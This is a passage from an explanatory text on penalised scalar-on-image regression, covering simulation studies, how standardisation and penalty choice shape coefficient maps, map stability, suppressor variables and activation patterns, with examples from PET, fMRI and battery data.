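The simulation has two error measures. The relative prediction error is the sum of squared errors in the predicted scores, divided by the sum of squared deviations of the scores from their mean. A value of 1 means the predictions are no better than ignoring the images and always predicting the mean score. The relative estimation error is the same ratio for the pixels of the coefficient image, so a value of 1 means the estimate is no better than a constant image with the true average at every pixel.

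At the lower noise level, the prediction error was close to 0.05 for every model except GMRF, whichever true coefficient image Happ and colleagues used. At the higher noise level, it was around 0.5. These values are close to the noise's share of the variance, so predicting with the true coefficient image would have given about the same error.

The estimation errors varied far more, and many were close to 1 or well above it. PCR2D did well on the principal-component image, as did Splines and FPCR on the smooth one. In these cases the planted image met the model's assumptions almost perfectly.

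Splines, FPCR and GMRF2 all recovered the bumpy image better than the three wavelet models did, which is surprising because wavelets can reproduce that image exactly. A possible reason is that the bumpy image, by the sparsity measure, is about as sparse in terms of wavelets as the smooth and principal-component images, so a preference for few wavelets gave no particular advantage.

For the sparse image, every model had a relative estimation error close to 1. PCR2D's error could not fall below 0.85, however good the data, because 85 per cent of this image's sum of squares lies outside the span of the principal components. The corresponding limit was 0.50 for the two spline models. The wavelet models had no such limit, since wavelets can represent the sparse image exactly, but their errors were no lower.

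SparseGMRF was designed for images of this kind, but its estimates were smooth and not at all sparse. The on-off switches had almost no effect on the fit, and the model behaved like an ordinary GMRF with variances chosen by cross-validation. A model's name and stated assumptions are therefore a poor guide to the assumptions in effect in a particular fit. SparseGMRF also used about 85 per cent of the study's total computing time.

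The estimates of the sparse image had medium to high correlations with one another but only moderate correlations with the true image. All the models used the same scans and scores, and several filled in the part of the image that the data did not determine with similar smooth patterns. Happ and colleagues recommend comparing models with different assumptions and looking for common features. Their result shows that such agreement is limited evidence, because an analyst with real scores would not know the true image and so would have seen the agreement without seeing the error.

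In a second study with seven of the models, Happ and colleagues moved the bumps, hills and spikes to random places in every run and drew new weights for the principal components. The results were very similar to those of the first study.

### A vague prior that failed

GMRF was also the exception on prediction. With 250 scans and the lower noise level, its median estimation error was 63.59 and its median prediction error was 0.71. Using 500 scans reduced the estimation error only to 58.75. The GMRF map had almost nothing in common with the truth or with the maps from the other models.

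GMRF2 has the same structure as GMRF and performed reasonably well. They differ only in their priors for the variance of the noise and the variance of the differences between neighbouring coefficients. GMRF uses an inverse gamma distribution with both parameters equal to 1, which many analysts regard as uninformative. GMRF2 uses an inverse gamma distribution that concentrates on very small variances.

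However, the first prior makes small variances very unlikely, giving a probability of less than 1 in 20,000 to any value below 0.1. This may explain part of the failure, since 250 scores provide limited information to outweigh a prior on 4,096 coefficients. Happ and colleagues conclude that the model needs a highly informative prior here, so an analyst can't avoid a strong assumption by choosing a prior that looks weak.

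### Does the gap remain on new images?

Happ and colleagues computed their prediction errors on the same scans they used to fit the models. Fitting noise in those scans can make the errors low, so these errors can't show that the models would predict equally well for new patients.

A later simulation by Menacher, Nichols and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Scalar-on-Image Cortical Surface Regression with a Relaxed-Thresholded Gaussian Process Prior*, includes this test. They simulated data from a known effect map with about 2,000 points on the surface of the brain. They fitted several models to 500 simulated subjects and tested them on 1,000 others, averaging the results over ten datasets. Their model, RTGP, assumes a smooth map and sets weak effects to zero. Another uses a horseshoe prior, which shrinks most coefficients strongly but allows a few to be large.

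| Model | R² on new subjects | Squared prediction error on new subjects | Squared coefficient error | Absolute coefficient error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horseshoe | 0.41 | 0.044 | 0.191 | 0.081 |
| Lasso | 0.40 | 0.045 | 0.222 | 0.079 |
| RTGP | 0.39 | 0.049 | 0.032 | 0.066 |
| Ridge | 0.35 | 0.048 | 0.035 | 0.115 |

(All errors are averages. Noise alone would give a squared prediction error of 0.040.)

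The lasso predicted outcomes for new subjects better than ridge did, but its squared coefficient error was more than six times as large. RTGP had the most accurate map and the largest squared prediction error of the four. Anyone choosing among these models by test error would have picked the horseshoe model, whose map was among the worst and whose 95 per cent intervals flagged no region. Menacher and colleagues attribute the similar test accuracy to non-identifiability, since many combinations of locations can predict the outcome.

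The two coefficient columns rank lasso and ridge differently. The lasso map is close to the truth at most points but has extreme values at a few, and these dominate when the errors are squared. Which map is more accurate therefore depends partly on whether a user is more concerned about many small errors or a few very large ones. RTGP gave the best map and found about 75 per cent of the truly active points, but about 44 per cent of the points it flagged were not active.

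### Separating differences that matter for prediction from those that don't

Happ and colleagues measure how far a map is from the truth. Schaeffer and colleagues ask which parts of that distance affect predictions. Their comparison uses the softened null space described earlier, and works as follows:

1. Take the map under study, A, and a reference map, B. The reference can come from another method, from engineering knowledge or, in a simulation, from the planted truth.
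2. Calculate the difference A − B.
3. Find the pattern v = −(γXᵀX + I)⁻¹(A − B), which minimises the earlier criterion.
4. Adjust γ until the change in prediction error reaches a chosen limit c. The error here is the root mean squared error divided by the range of the scores.
5. Compare A + v with B. The differences that remain are the ones that affect the predictions most.

If u is one of the unit-length patterns in the singular value decomposition of X, and d is the length of Xu, then v removes a fraction 1/(1 + γd²) of the difference along u. It removes all of the difference in the null space, half of it where γd² = 1, and very little where the images vary strongly.

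The useful choice of γ is one at which the change reaches c, as Schaeffer and colleagues did in their battery examples. The published rule is to take the largest γ that keeps the change within c, but there is no largest value because every sufficiently large γ meets that condition.

In the three-pixel example, let A be the ridge answer (⅓, ⅔, ⅓). If B is (1, 0, 1), the whole difference B − A lies in the null space, so A + v equals B. If B is (1, 0, 0), the exact null space version gives A + v = (⅔, ⅓, ⅔). The remaining difference between B and A + v is why B gives a different prediction for the second image.

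A close match after the adjustment shows only that the data hardly distinguish A from B. It is not evidence for B, because the same ridge answer would move all the way to (0, 1, 0) if the analyst supplied that as the reference.

### Parabolas with a flat truth

Schaeffer and colleagues' simplest test uses 50 curves, each measured at 201 points. Each curve is a random multiple of the same parabola, d², with d running from 1 to 3. The score is the average height of the curve, so the true coefficient is 1/201 at every point. They added a little noise to the curves and the scores.

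Partial least squares with one component returned a parabola instead of the true flat line. Without noise, all the curves are multiples of that parabola, so the row space contains nothing else, and partial least squares can only return coefficients in the row space. The coefficients run from about 0.18 times the true value at the left end to 1.61 times at the right, a ninefold difference between points with equal true coefficients.

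The predictions were almost identical to those of the true coefficients, which had an error of 0.105 per cent because of the noise. With γ = 10, the comparison method changed the parabola to a shape very close to the true, flat coefficients without noticeably changing its accuracy. Ridge gave a slightly noisier parabola. The fused lasso, which is biased towards flat stretches, recovered the true coefficients almost exactly. If the true coefficients had been parabolic, however, the same bias would have produced the wrong shape, and these data would have shown almost no sign of the error.

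### What standardising the columns does to the map

Analysts often standardise the inputs before fitting, subtracting the mean of each column of X and dividing the column by its standard deviation. This affects the fitted relationship in penalised regression, but not in unpenalised regression with a unique solution. *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression* (Larsson and Wallin, 2025) explains that the penalty acts on the coefficients of the scaled inputs, and the analyst then divides each coefficient by its input's scale to return to the original units.

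For ridge regression, the penalty on a coefficient in original units is then sⱼ²βⱼ² instead of βⱼ², where sⱼ is the standard deviation of column j. A large coefficient therefore adds little to the penalty where the images hardly vary. The ridge solution in scaled units is orthogonal to the null space of the scaled data, but once converted to original units it generally isn't orthogonal to the null space of X.

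The noiseless parabolas show how much this can matter. If the penalty is very weak and the analyst divides each column by its standard deviation raised to the power a, ridge returns coefficients proportional to d²⁻⁴ᵃ:

- With no scaling (a = 0), the coefficients rise ninefold from left to right.
- With the square root of the standard deviation (a = ½), they are constant and equal to the truth.
- With full standardisation (a = 1), they fall ninefold from left to right.

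All three maps make the same predictions. The scaling alone decides whether the right end looks most important or least important.

Schaeffer and colleagues found both benefits and drawbacks in measurements of 41 lithium-ion batteries. For each battery, the input is the difference in discharge capacity between its 100th and 10th cycles at each of 1,000 voltages. Schaeffer and colleagues kept these measurements and constructed two artificial scores. They used partial least squares to recover the coefficients and set c = 0.01 per cent in the comparison.

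In the first case, the true coefficients were the same at every voltage. Without standardisation, the fitted coefficients deviated from this constant value, especially between 3.2 and 3.5 volts, where the batteries differ little from one another. Most of the deviation was close to the null space. Standardisation brought the fitted coefficients closer to the true ones, and the comparison method could remove nearly all of the remaining visible difference.

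In the second case, the true coefficient at each voltage was the average of the measurements at that voltage. This time the unstandardised data gave a good map with three components. The standardised data needed six components and gave a map with sharp spikes, the worst between 3.2 and 3.5 volts, although the prediction accuracy was about the same. Both the variation between batteries and the signal-to-noise ratio are low in this range, so dividing by the small standard deviation amplified the noise.

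Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that standardisation suits coefficients of similar size, while leaving the data unstandardised suits coefficients that grow with the variation in the data. The parabolas are a counterexample to the first conclusion, since their true coefficients are all equal and full standardisation still gives a ninefold slope. This is because standardisation favours equal effects per standard deviation, whereas the parabolas have equal effects per unit. As a compromise for noisy columns, Schaeffer and colleagues suggest scaling each column so that its variance matches its normalised signal-to-noise ratio.

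The effect also occurs outside curves and images. Larsson and Wallin fitted the lasso to four ordinary datasets, once after standardising and once after dividing each column by its largest absolute value. In one dataset, the five largest coefficients from the first fit were all exactly zero in the second. Their theory covers uncorrelated inputs, mainly binary ones, so its formulas don't apply directly to neighbouring pixels. The mechanism still applies, and it is why they describe scaling as part of the model.

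### Penalty strength and curved relationships

The strength of a penalty also affects the map. Schaeffer, Droop and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretation of High-Dimensional Regression Coefficients by Comparison with Linearized Compressing Features*, calculated artificial scores from the battery curves with two non-linear formulas, a sum of squares and a sum of sines. Their reference map was the slope of each formula at the average curve, rescaled to fit the scores.

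With a very strong penalty, the ridge map mostly followed the variation in the data, even for the sine formula, whose reference map looks quite different. A weaker penalty brought the map closer to the reference. Cross-validation chose a still weaker penalty, which made the coefficients larger and made them change faster from one voltage to the next. The penalty that predicted best therefore did not give the map closest to the reference. Some of the extra detail helped the linear model approximate a curved relationship, but it would be a mistake to read each wiggle as a separate effect of voltage.

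### Choosing what to plant

Which method estimates the coefficients best depends largely on the true image chosen for the simulation. In *On identification in ill-posed linear regression*, Finocchio and Krivobokova (2025) simulated 500 datasets, each with 200 observations of 1,000 inputs. Five hidden factors determined the score, no small set of inputs could replace them, and some patterns irrelevant to the score varied strongly. Partial least squares estimated the coefficients well. Principal component regression and the elastic net (the ridge-lasso combination) were badly biased, even though the simulation supplied the correct number of dimensions. The result is convincing for data of this kind, but the single setting tested has exactly the features that mislead the other two methods. Happ and colleagues found that principal component regression was the best method when the true image was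 made of principal components.

A simulation also needs a target against which to measure error. Finocchio and Krivobokova consider two inputs with a correlation of 0.98, of which only the first affects the score, with a coefficient of 1. They argue that the data can hardly separate the two, so the sensible target is a coefficient of ½ for each. Against this target, the sparse answer (1, 0) has a relative error of 1, and partial least squares with one component has an error of about 0.014. Against the true coefficients, the errors are 0 and about 0.70, respectively. The sparse answer also predicts best. The true coefficients are the better target for learning which input drives the score, while ½ for each might suit someone who wants a stable description of the pair.

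Happ and colleagues recommend that analysts plant hypothetical coefficient images in their own scans before interpreting a real map. This can show which features the method can recover with the available images and sample size. With the PET scans, for example, none of the nine models recovered two small spikes well, so the absence of such spikes from a real map is weak evidence that they don't exist. Recovering a planted smooth image is no evidence that the real coefficient image is smooth. The models predicted scores generated from the smooth and sparse images about equally well, and real scores have no planted image to compare the maps with.

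## Real data analysed under different penalties

Happ and colleagues also fitted their nine models to the real cognitive scores from the Alzheimer's study. These data have no planted image, so we can only compare the maps with one another and with what doctors know about the disease.

### Nine maps of the same 754 people

Eight of the nine models had a relative prediction error of about 0.6, so in these models the scans, age, gender and years of education together accounted for about 40 per cent of the variation in the square-rooted scores. The exception was GMRF, whose vague prior had also failed in the simulations. As in the simulations, the errors were calculated on the data used to fit the models, not on new patients.

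Happ and colleagues computed a 95 per cent interval for every pixel and flagged the pixels whose interval excluded zero. The flagged regions differed considerably in size, place and shape, and the maps themselves often looked like their model's assumptions:

| Model | Appearance of the map |
|---|---|
| Splines, FPCR | Very smooth, with large, mostly round flagged areas |
| SparseGMRF | Finer detail, with unflagged pixels inside the flagged regions |
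| GMRF2 | Slightly more fine detail, and no flagged pixels at all |
| WCR, WPLS, WNET | Small structures with abrupt changes between positive and negative |
| PCR2D | Rectangular streaks |

The streaks come from how PCR2D builds its principal components, not from Alzheimer's disease. It multiplies a horizontal profile by a vertical one for each component, and sums of such products tend to look streaky.

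Models that assume smoothness produced very similar maps. The correlation was 92 per cent between SparseGMRF and FPCR, 91 per cent between SparseGMRF and GMRF2, and 90 per cent between FPCR and Splines. But SparseGMRF flagged several regions as significant, while GMRF2 flagged none. The correlation between two maps doesn't depend on the width of their intervals, so two analysts could publish nearly the same map and disagree about whether any of it is significant.

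Some of the flagged pixels may also be false positives. If every true coefficient were zero, correct 95 per cent intervals would still exclude zero at about 205 of the 4,096 pixels on average. Happ and colleagues warn that their intervals may flag too many pixels, because most of the intervals are calculated separately for each pixel and don't account for the uncertainty from choosing the tuning parameters.

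Even the coefficients for age, gender and education varied between models. Their signs were the same in all eight models, with worse scores for older people and better scores for women and people with more education. But the interval from one model sometimes did not contain the estimate from another, possibly because the scan accounted for different parts of the score in different models.

### Do recurring features deserve more trust?

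In most of the maps, coefficients were negative in the centre of the image, around the cingulate gyrus (a region involved in emotion, learning and memory), and at the lower right, around the supramarginal gyrus, which helps to process language. They were positive at the upper left and right, near the primary motor cortex, and at the lower left, near the right angular gyrus.

Happ and colleagues interpret the common features, plausibly, as driven by the data, but the simulation with two small spikes showed that maps can resemble one another more than they resemble the truth. Agreement among Splines, FPCR, GMRF2 and SparseGMRF adds little evidence, because all four favour smooth maps. The central region has better support because it also stands out in the wavelet maps, which rest on a different assumption. Happ and colleagues suspect that the smoother models blurred it.

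Medical evidence also supports the central region. Happ and colleagues cite a 1997 paper by Minoshima and colleagues, which found reduced metabolism in the posterior cingulate cortex in very early Alzheimer's disease. The positive regions have no such support. Taken at face value, they imply that higher glucose uptake near the motor cortex goes with worse cognition, which Happ and colleagues call "more difficult to interpret".

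Both kinds of region recurred, so a reader who believes in one and doubts the other is relying on medical knowledge, not recurrence. That knowledge applies only loosely to the map, because the 1997 finding concerns uptake in one region by itself, while a coefficient describes the effect of a pixel with all the others held fixed.

Happ and colleagues also compared the smoothness and sparsity of the real maps with those from the simulations. They found that the real maps matched none of the simulated patterns, and took this as a hint that none of the models has quite the right assumptions.

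### Battery life

The battery measurements described earlier come from a dataset originally collected to predict cycle life, the number of times a battery can be charged and discharged before its capacity falls below 80 per cent of the nominal value. Schaeffer and colleagues used the measurements to predict the logarithm of cycle life. They fitted the fused lasso and partial least squares to the 41 batteries, with and without standardising the columns, and tested the fitted models on two further sets.

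| Root-mean-square error, in cycles | Fused lasso | Partial least squares | Fused lasso, standardised | Partial least squares, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training set (41 batteries) | 68 | 83 | 62 | 57 |
| First test set (42) | 115 | 116 | 105 | 102 |
| Second test set (40) | 198 | 217 | 192 | 174 |

Partial least squares used five components on the original scale, selected by cross-validation, and nine after standardisation. Standardisation improved both methods on every set. It also changed the coefficients considerably between 3.2 and 3.4 volts. The fused lasso map gained a peak near 3.35 volts that was absent on the original scale because the batteries differ so little there.

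The two methods had similarly shaped maps on the original scale, but the partial least squares map was more jagged. Schaeffer and colleagues prefer the fused lasso map because it has three clear regions, for which they offer physical explanations:

- Around 2.0 to 2.1 volts, the coefficients reflect the overall loss of capacity between cycles 10 and 100.
- A negative peak near 2.4 volts may come from defects in the cathode, in which iron atoms sit in the wrong place in the crystal.
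- Several peaks between 2.9 and 3.3 volts lie where the electrodes change from one phase to another as the battery discharges. They may reflect changes in the slope of the nearly flat parts of the voltage curve.

The prediction errors give little support to these explanations. On the first test set, the original-scale methods differ by one cycle. On the second, the fused lasso is better by 19 cycles without standardisation and worse by 18 cycles with it. The last result depends heavily on six long-lived batteries, which account for about 69 per cent of the standardised fused lasso's squared error. On the other 34 batteries, the standardised fused lasso has the lower error, 115 cycles against 132. An older model uses only the variance of each battery's curve, so it has no map of voltages to interpret. Its error on the full second set is 196 cycles, about the same as the original-scale fused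 lasso's.

A more direct check is to split the fused lasso map into its row-space and null-space parts and discard the null-space part. Schaeffer and colleagues did this, and the remaining map was harder to interpret but gave exactly the same predictions for the training batteries. The clean steps that make the fused lasso map readable therefore depend partly on the null-space part, which came from the penalty and about which the 41 training lifetimes contain no information.

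The fused lasso would be a sensible way to fill in what the data do not determine if electrochemists had physical reasons to expect, before seeing any fit, that the effect of voltage is constant within certain ranges and changes sharply between them. The explanations above are weaker support for this penalty because they are for peaks that the analysis had already found.

The explanation for the 2.4-volt peak has the most outside evidence. The defects take about 0.55 electronvolts to form, and researchers have repaired them with citric acid in a reaction with a similar energy, 0.58 electronvolts. This makes the mechanism credible, but it doesn't show that these defects caused some of the batteries to fail early. Repairing them in some cells and measuring the effect on lifetime would be a better test. For the peaks at higher voltages, Schaeffer and colleagues note that the batteries discharged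 fast enough to empty in about fifteen minutes, which may suppress the phase changes. The link with lifetime might then come from internal resistance instead.

### A case in which accuracy separated the penalties

In the fMRI experiment of Michel and colleagues, ten volunteers looked at objects of three sizes. The between-subject analysis used 120 brain images, twelve from each person, with about 70,000 voxels per image. Each model learned from nine people's images to predict object size, then predicted the sizes the tenth person had seen from that person's images.

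Total variation regression explained 84 per cent of the variance in size, compared with 78 per cent for the elastic net and 77 per cent for support vector regression (a linear method with a ridge-type penalty). The p-values for the two differences were 0.047 and 0.028. With only ten people, this is moderate evidence, and neither difference would remain significant after a simple correction for two comparisons. When Michel and colleagues trained and tested within the same person, total variation regression explained 92 per cent of the variance and the elastic net 90 per cent, a difference that was not significant.

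The comparison might unfairly favour total variation, because Michel and colleagues chose its penalty strength after looking at cross-validated accuracy on the same between-subject data, whereas they chose those of the other methods within each training set. But total variation's accuracy hardly changed for penalty strengths from 0.0005 to 0.5, so the choice probably mattered little. A preliminary step that selected the most promising voxels also helped the other methods. Without it, accuracy fell to 76 per cent for support vector regression and 64 per cent for the elastic net.

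Accuracy can differ between these penalties because predicting from a new person's brain is harder than predicting from another scan of the same brain. Active areas vary slightly in position from person to person, so a model that averages over a patch of voxels is more likely to include them in a new brain than one that relies on a few scattered voxels. The elastic net used only 21 voxels. The three main clusters in the total variation map had 25, 103 and 193 voxels, all in the occipital cortex at the back of the brain, where earlier work had also found responses to object size.

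The result is good evidence that averaging over patches helps when predicting for new people, but weaker evidence that the true coefficients are constant within each patch. Averaging would help with misaligned brains even if each person's own coefficients varied within a patch. On another task, in which Michel and colleagues predicted which of four objects a person was viewing, total variation was only about as accurate as a support vector classifier.

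Accuracy was also almost no help in choosing the strength of the penalty. It stayed nearly constant over a thousandfold range of strengths, even though stronger penalties within that range gathered the weights in the maps into fewer clusters.

### Choosing a penalty by the stability of its map

Accuracy is often not enough to choose between penalties, so some researchers also check whether the map stays the same when the data change slightly. Stability is a particular concern for the lasso. *Assessing and tuning brain decoders* (2016) reports that the lasso selects "somewhat randomly" among neighbouring voxels that respond alike, and that its map changes visibly with the penalty strength. Maps from ridge-type penalties often change little.

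In *Model sparsity and brain pattern interpretation of classification models in neuroimaging*, Rasmussen, Madsen and colleagues (2012) split fMRI data into halves, fitted a classifier to each half and correlated the two maps. They repeated this for three kinds of classifier and a range of penalty strengths. The penalty strengths that gave the most accurate predictions did not give the most reproducible maps, and maps from models tuned only for accuracy could miss known parts of brain networks.

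A later comparison by Baldassarre, Pontil and Mourão-Miranda (2017), in *Sparsity Is Better with Stability*, applied the idea to six penalties. The data were 1,344 scans of 16 men looking at pleasant or unpleasant pictures, with 122,128 voxels per scan. For each penalty, Baldassarre and colleagues plotted accuracy against stability at different strengths and chose the strength closest to the ideal corner, where both equal 1. One of their measures of stability was the correlation between maps. The other was the corrected overlap,

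(voxels used by both maps − number expected by chance) / voxels used by the larger map.

The results below compare choosing by accuracy alone with choosing by both accuracy and corrected overlap. All figures are percentages from tests on people left out of the fit.

| Penalty | Accuracy | Voxels used | Corrected overlap | Accuracy, joint choice | Voxels used, joint choice | Corrected overlap, joint choice |
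|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 86.3 | 0.64 | 52 | 82.1 | 0.25 | 59 |
| Elastic net | 88.0 | 84.1 | 2 | 84.1 | 3.0 | 81 |
| Sparse total variation | 85.9 | 12.4 | 20 | 81.0 | 2.6 | 67 |
| Sparse Laplacian | 87.1 | 10.8 | 35 | 81.7 | 1.2 | 52 |

(Sparse total variation is the three-dimensional fused lasso. The sparse Laplacian combines the lasso penalty with a penalty on squared differences between neighbours.)

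With the joint criterion, the four penalties gave similar maps, and the five strongest clusters in each were in nearly the same places, including visual areas and the anterior cingulate. Baldassarre and colleagues conclude that the criterion for choosing the penalty's strength may matter more than its type.

Part of this convergence comes from the criterion. Two maps that each use 84 per cent of the voxels share most of them by chance, so their corrected overlap has to be low. The criterion therefore favours sparse maps whatever the method, and sparse maps of the same strong signals tend to look alike. Agreement also depends greatly on how it is measured. When the elastic net was chosen for accuracy, its maps had a correlation of 92 per cent but a corrected overlap of only 2 per cent.

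The joint criterion also reduced accuracy by about four to five percentage points. Baldassarre and colleagues report that the loss was not significant, but they used Welch's t-test, which assumes the two sets of results are independent. Both sets came from the same 16 people, so a paired test would probably have been more sensitive. For the sparse Laplacian, choosing by accuracy and correlation gave better results on every measure, with an accuracy of 86.2 per cent and a corrected overlap of 75 per cent.

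More recent work on brain age judges penalties by sensitivity to disease rather than stability. A brain-age model predicts a person's age from a scan, and researchers treat an overestimate as a possible sign of disease. In data on 46,381 people, Schulz, Siegel and Ritter (2025), in *Brain-age models with lower age prediction accuracy have higher sensitivity*, found that ridge regression predicted age best with a penalty strength of about 1,000, but separated patients from healthy people best, for most conditions, at about 100,000. The first model relied most on features such as the volume of the pons (part of the brainstem), and the second on total grey matter volume. A shortage of data can't explain the difference, because there were far more people than inputs (about 1,400). The two models suit different purposes, and neither list of features is a neutral account of how the brain ages.

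### Why a stable map can still be wrong

Kia, Vega Pons and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability of Multivariate Brain Maps in Linear Brain Decoding*, give a formula that separates stability from correctness. Suppose an analyst fits the same method to m resampled datasets and scales each map to length 1, giving w₁, …, wₘ. Let t be the true map, also of length 1, and let a be the average of the wⱼ. The average cosine similarity between the fitted maps and the truth is then

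a·t = ‖a‖ × cos(a, t).

The first factor, ‖a‖, equals the average similarity between the fitted maps and the direction of their average. Kia and colleagues call it reproducibility. The second factor, which they call representativeness, is the similarity between the average map and the truth. Resampling can estimate reproducibility but gives no information about representativeness.

In the three-pixel example, the lasso gives (0, 1, 0) when the truth is (1, 0, 1). If the middle pixel always equals the sum of the outer two and there is little noise, each new sample gives nearly the same wrong answer. Its reproducibility is close to 1 and its representativeness is 0. Collecting more data of the same kind would make the answer more stable without correcting it.

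A strong penalty can also make maps stable by reducing the influence of the data. Baldassarre and colleagues point out that a model with a single fixed non-zero coefficient would have perfectly stable maps, which is why they never select on stability alone. Their resampling also makes stability easy to achieve, since any two of their training sets share 14 of 15 people. Rasmussen and colleagues use half-splits, which are a stricter test because the halves share no data.

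Some stability measures guarantee a good result for certain methods. In *Stability and interpretability of penalized logistic regression models*, an analysis of breast cancer data, ridge, lasso and elastic net all predicted almost perfectly. Ridge had the highest stability because it kept every variable in every resampled dataset, but it would do this with any data because it almost never sets a coefficient to exactly zero.

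Another common check is to vary the penalty strength and look for a range in which the coefficients stop changing. *Interpretability of linear regression models of glassy dynamics* (2025) divides the coefficients by the largest in their group, then uses this check to judge which structural features predict how particles move in a glass-forming liquid. The three-pixel ridge map has the same shape at every penalty strength, so it would pass this check whether the true map was (0, 1, 0) or (1, 0, 1).

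Artificial data can also make coefficients more stable. *Task-guided generative adversarial networks for synthesizing and augmenting structural connectivity matrices* describes a neural network that generates extra examples of brain wiring for training a predictor of cognitive traits. The predictor's coefficients varied less with these examples than with those from an older generator, and its predictions for new people improved. According to the paper, however, low variation is necessary but not sufficient for identifying the connections that matter. The generated examples contain no new brain measurements, so some of the added stability may come from regularities in the generator.

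To estimate the missing factor, an analyst needs a stand-in for the true map. For magnetoencephalography, which records the magnetic fields of brain activity, Kia and colleagues use the difference between the average signals in the two experimental conditions. In simulations where the true map was known, the resulting score was consistently too high, but it rose and fell with the true similarity as the penalty changed. They limit the method to responses that occur at a fixed time after a stimulus, and warn that a poor stand-in would give a very poor estimate. Choosing a penalty this way favours maps that resemble a difference of averages, and so assumes that the true map resembles one too.

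## Suppressor variables and the difference between weights and associations

The maps discussed so far have been doubtful because the data determined the coefficients poorly or not at all. A coefficient can also mislead when the data determine it exactly.

Chen, Tam and colleagues (2022) give a small example in *Shared and unique brain network features predict cognitive, personality, and mental health*. A researcher wants to predict a cognitive score from two brain scan measurements. Input 1 equals the score minus the person's head motion in the scanner, and input 2 equals the head motion. Adding the two inputs gives the score exactly, so a linear model with weights of 1 and 1 predicts it perfectly. If score and motion vary independently, no other linear model does. There is no null space and no need for a penalty, yet half of the total weight is on head motion, which is unrelated to cognition.

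Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. It is unrelated to the target, but a good model uses it to cancel noise in another input. If score and motion both have a variance of 1, the best linear model with input 1 alone explains half the variance of the score. Input 2 alone explains none of the variance, but a model with both inputs explains all of it.

The second weight is still a correct regression coefficient. Among people with the same value of input 1, those who moved one unit more score one point higher, because with the same score their input 1 would be lower. But it would be a mistake to conclude that people who move more tend to score higher, or that moving more raises the prediction. Moving one unit more raises input 2 by one and lowers input 1 by one, which leaves the prediction unchanged.

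### Suppressors in classifiers

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) shows that the suppressor can even get the larger weight. In one example, two groups differ by 3 units on average in the first channel and not at all in the second. The noise in the two channels is negatively correlated, and the best possible classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. If the noise is normally distributed, adding the second channel cuts the error rate from about 7 per cent to about 1 per cent.

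In another of their examples, a classifier that detects the brain's response to a stimulus may put a large weight on activity recorded before the stimulus, because subtracting this baseline makes the response easier to detect. Someone reading the weights might wrongly conclude that the brain responded before the stimulus.

Penalties don't reliably remove suppressors. Suppose the lasso minimises half the mean squared error plus λ times the sum of the absolute weights. In the head-motion example it returns weights of 1 − 2λ and 1 − 3λ, so the suppressor keeps a positive weight until λ reaches ⅓. At that point the model leaves 56 per cent of the score's variance unexplained. An analyst who tunes the penalty for accuracy would keep the suppressor.

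### From weights to an activation pattern

Haufe and colleagues propose reporting a different map, which they call the activation pattern. A predictive model computes a prediction from the inputs, ŷ = wᵀx. They reverse the direction and describe the inputs in terms of the prediction:

x = aŷ + ε,

where a has one entry per input and the remainder ε is uncorrelated with ŷ. Assume that all variables have mean zero. Multiplying both sides by ŷ and averaging removes ε and leaves cov(x, ŷ) = a var(ŷ), so

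a = cov(x, ŷ) / var(ŷ) = Σw / (wᵀΣw),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. Each entry is the slope from a separate regression of one input on the prediction. In the head-motion example the prediction equals the score, which has a covariance of 1 with input 1 and 0 with input 2. The pattern is therefore (1, 0), although the weights are (1, 1).

If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variances, the pattern is proportional to the weights, so the distinction between them disappears. Neighbouring pixels are far too correlated to meet this condition.

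With centred data, Σw equals Xᵀ(Xw)/n, where Xw is the list of predictions. Two models that make the same predictions on a given set of images therefore have the same pattern, even if their weights differ.

The three-pixel example shows this once we add a sign-reversed copy of each image and its score, so that the pixels and scores all average zero. All four maps in the earlier table still predict every score, and all have the pattern (½, 1, ½).

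The data thus determine the pattern even though they do not determine the coefficients, because the pattern measures each pixel's association with the outcome rather than its own effect. If the true coefficients are (1, 0, 1), the middle pixel has no effect of its own but still gets the highest value in the pattern, because it always equals the sum of the two pixels that do have an effect.

### How much the model contributes to its pattern

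When a model fits the training scores perfectly, ŷ equals y, and the pattern is the covariance of each pixel with the actual score, up to scale. A researcher could have made this map one pixel at a time, without fitting any model to the whole image. Haufe and colleagues prove that this also holds for ordinary least squares when the fit is imperfect.

With a penalty, the pattern and the univariate map differ. *Network-level enrichment provides a framework for biological interpretation of machine learning results*, which predicts age from brain connectivity, explains that the pattern uses the covariance with predicted age, while a univariate map uses actual age.

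Ridge regression minimizes the mean squared error plus λ times the sum of squared weights. Along a direction in which the images have variance s and covariance c with the score, the weight is c/(s + λ) and the pattern, before scaling, is sc/(s + λ). With λ = 0.1, a direction of variance 0.01 has a weight of 9.1c and a pattern value of 0.09c, while a direction of variance 10 has a weight of 0.099c and a pattern value of 0.99c. The weights magnify the directions in which images hardly vary, where the data are least informative. The ridge pattern is the pixelwise map with these least certain components shrunk.

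Haufe and colleagues tested both kinds of map on simulated recordings from an 8 × 8 grid of channels. The signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, and a much stronger distractor in the upper left and upper right. They fitted logistic regression, with and without penalties, to 1,000 samples in each of 100 datasets. The table gives the correlation of each map with the true signal pattern.

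| Map | Correlation with the true pattern |
|---|---|
| Weights, no penalty | 0.44 |
| Weights, lasso penalty | 0.65 |
| Weights, ridge penalty | 0.76 |
| Correlation of each channel with the class | 0.87 |
| Covariance of each channel with the class, and all activation patterns | 0.96 to 0.99 |

All the weight maps had large values in the upper right corner, where there was no signal. These values were so stable across datasets that a significance test would have flagged them. The comparison favours patterns by design, though, because its target was where the signal appears rather than how best to extract it. The pixelwise covariance, which needs no classifier, also did as well as the best patterns.

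Their scalp recordings of electrical brain activity can be checked against physics, because a single source in the brain produces a smooth, predictable distribution of voltage across the electrodes. For five components of the resting alpha rhythm, the distribution from the best-fitting single source correlated at 0.96 to 0.98 with the activation pattern, but only at 0.27 to 0.56 with the weights. This is good evidence that the patterns, unlike the weights, resemble what a source in the brain would produce.

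### What the pattern hides

The independence from w has a drawback, which Mauri, Cerri and colleagues (2023) show in *A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction* using brain scans of 2,600 people. They trained two linear models to predict age, one with every weight fixed at zero outside a box around the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the middle of the brain, and the other with every weight fixed at zero in one hemisphere. Both models still predicted well, with average errors within 6 per cent of an unrestricted model's.

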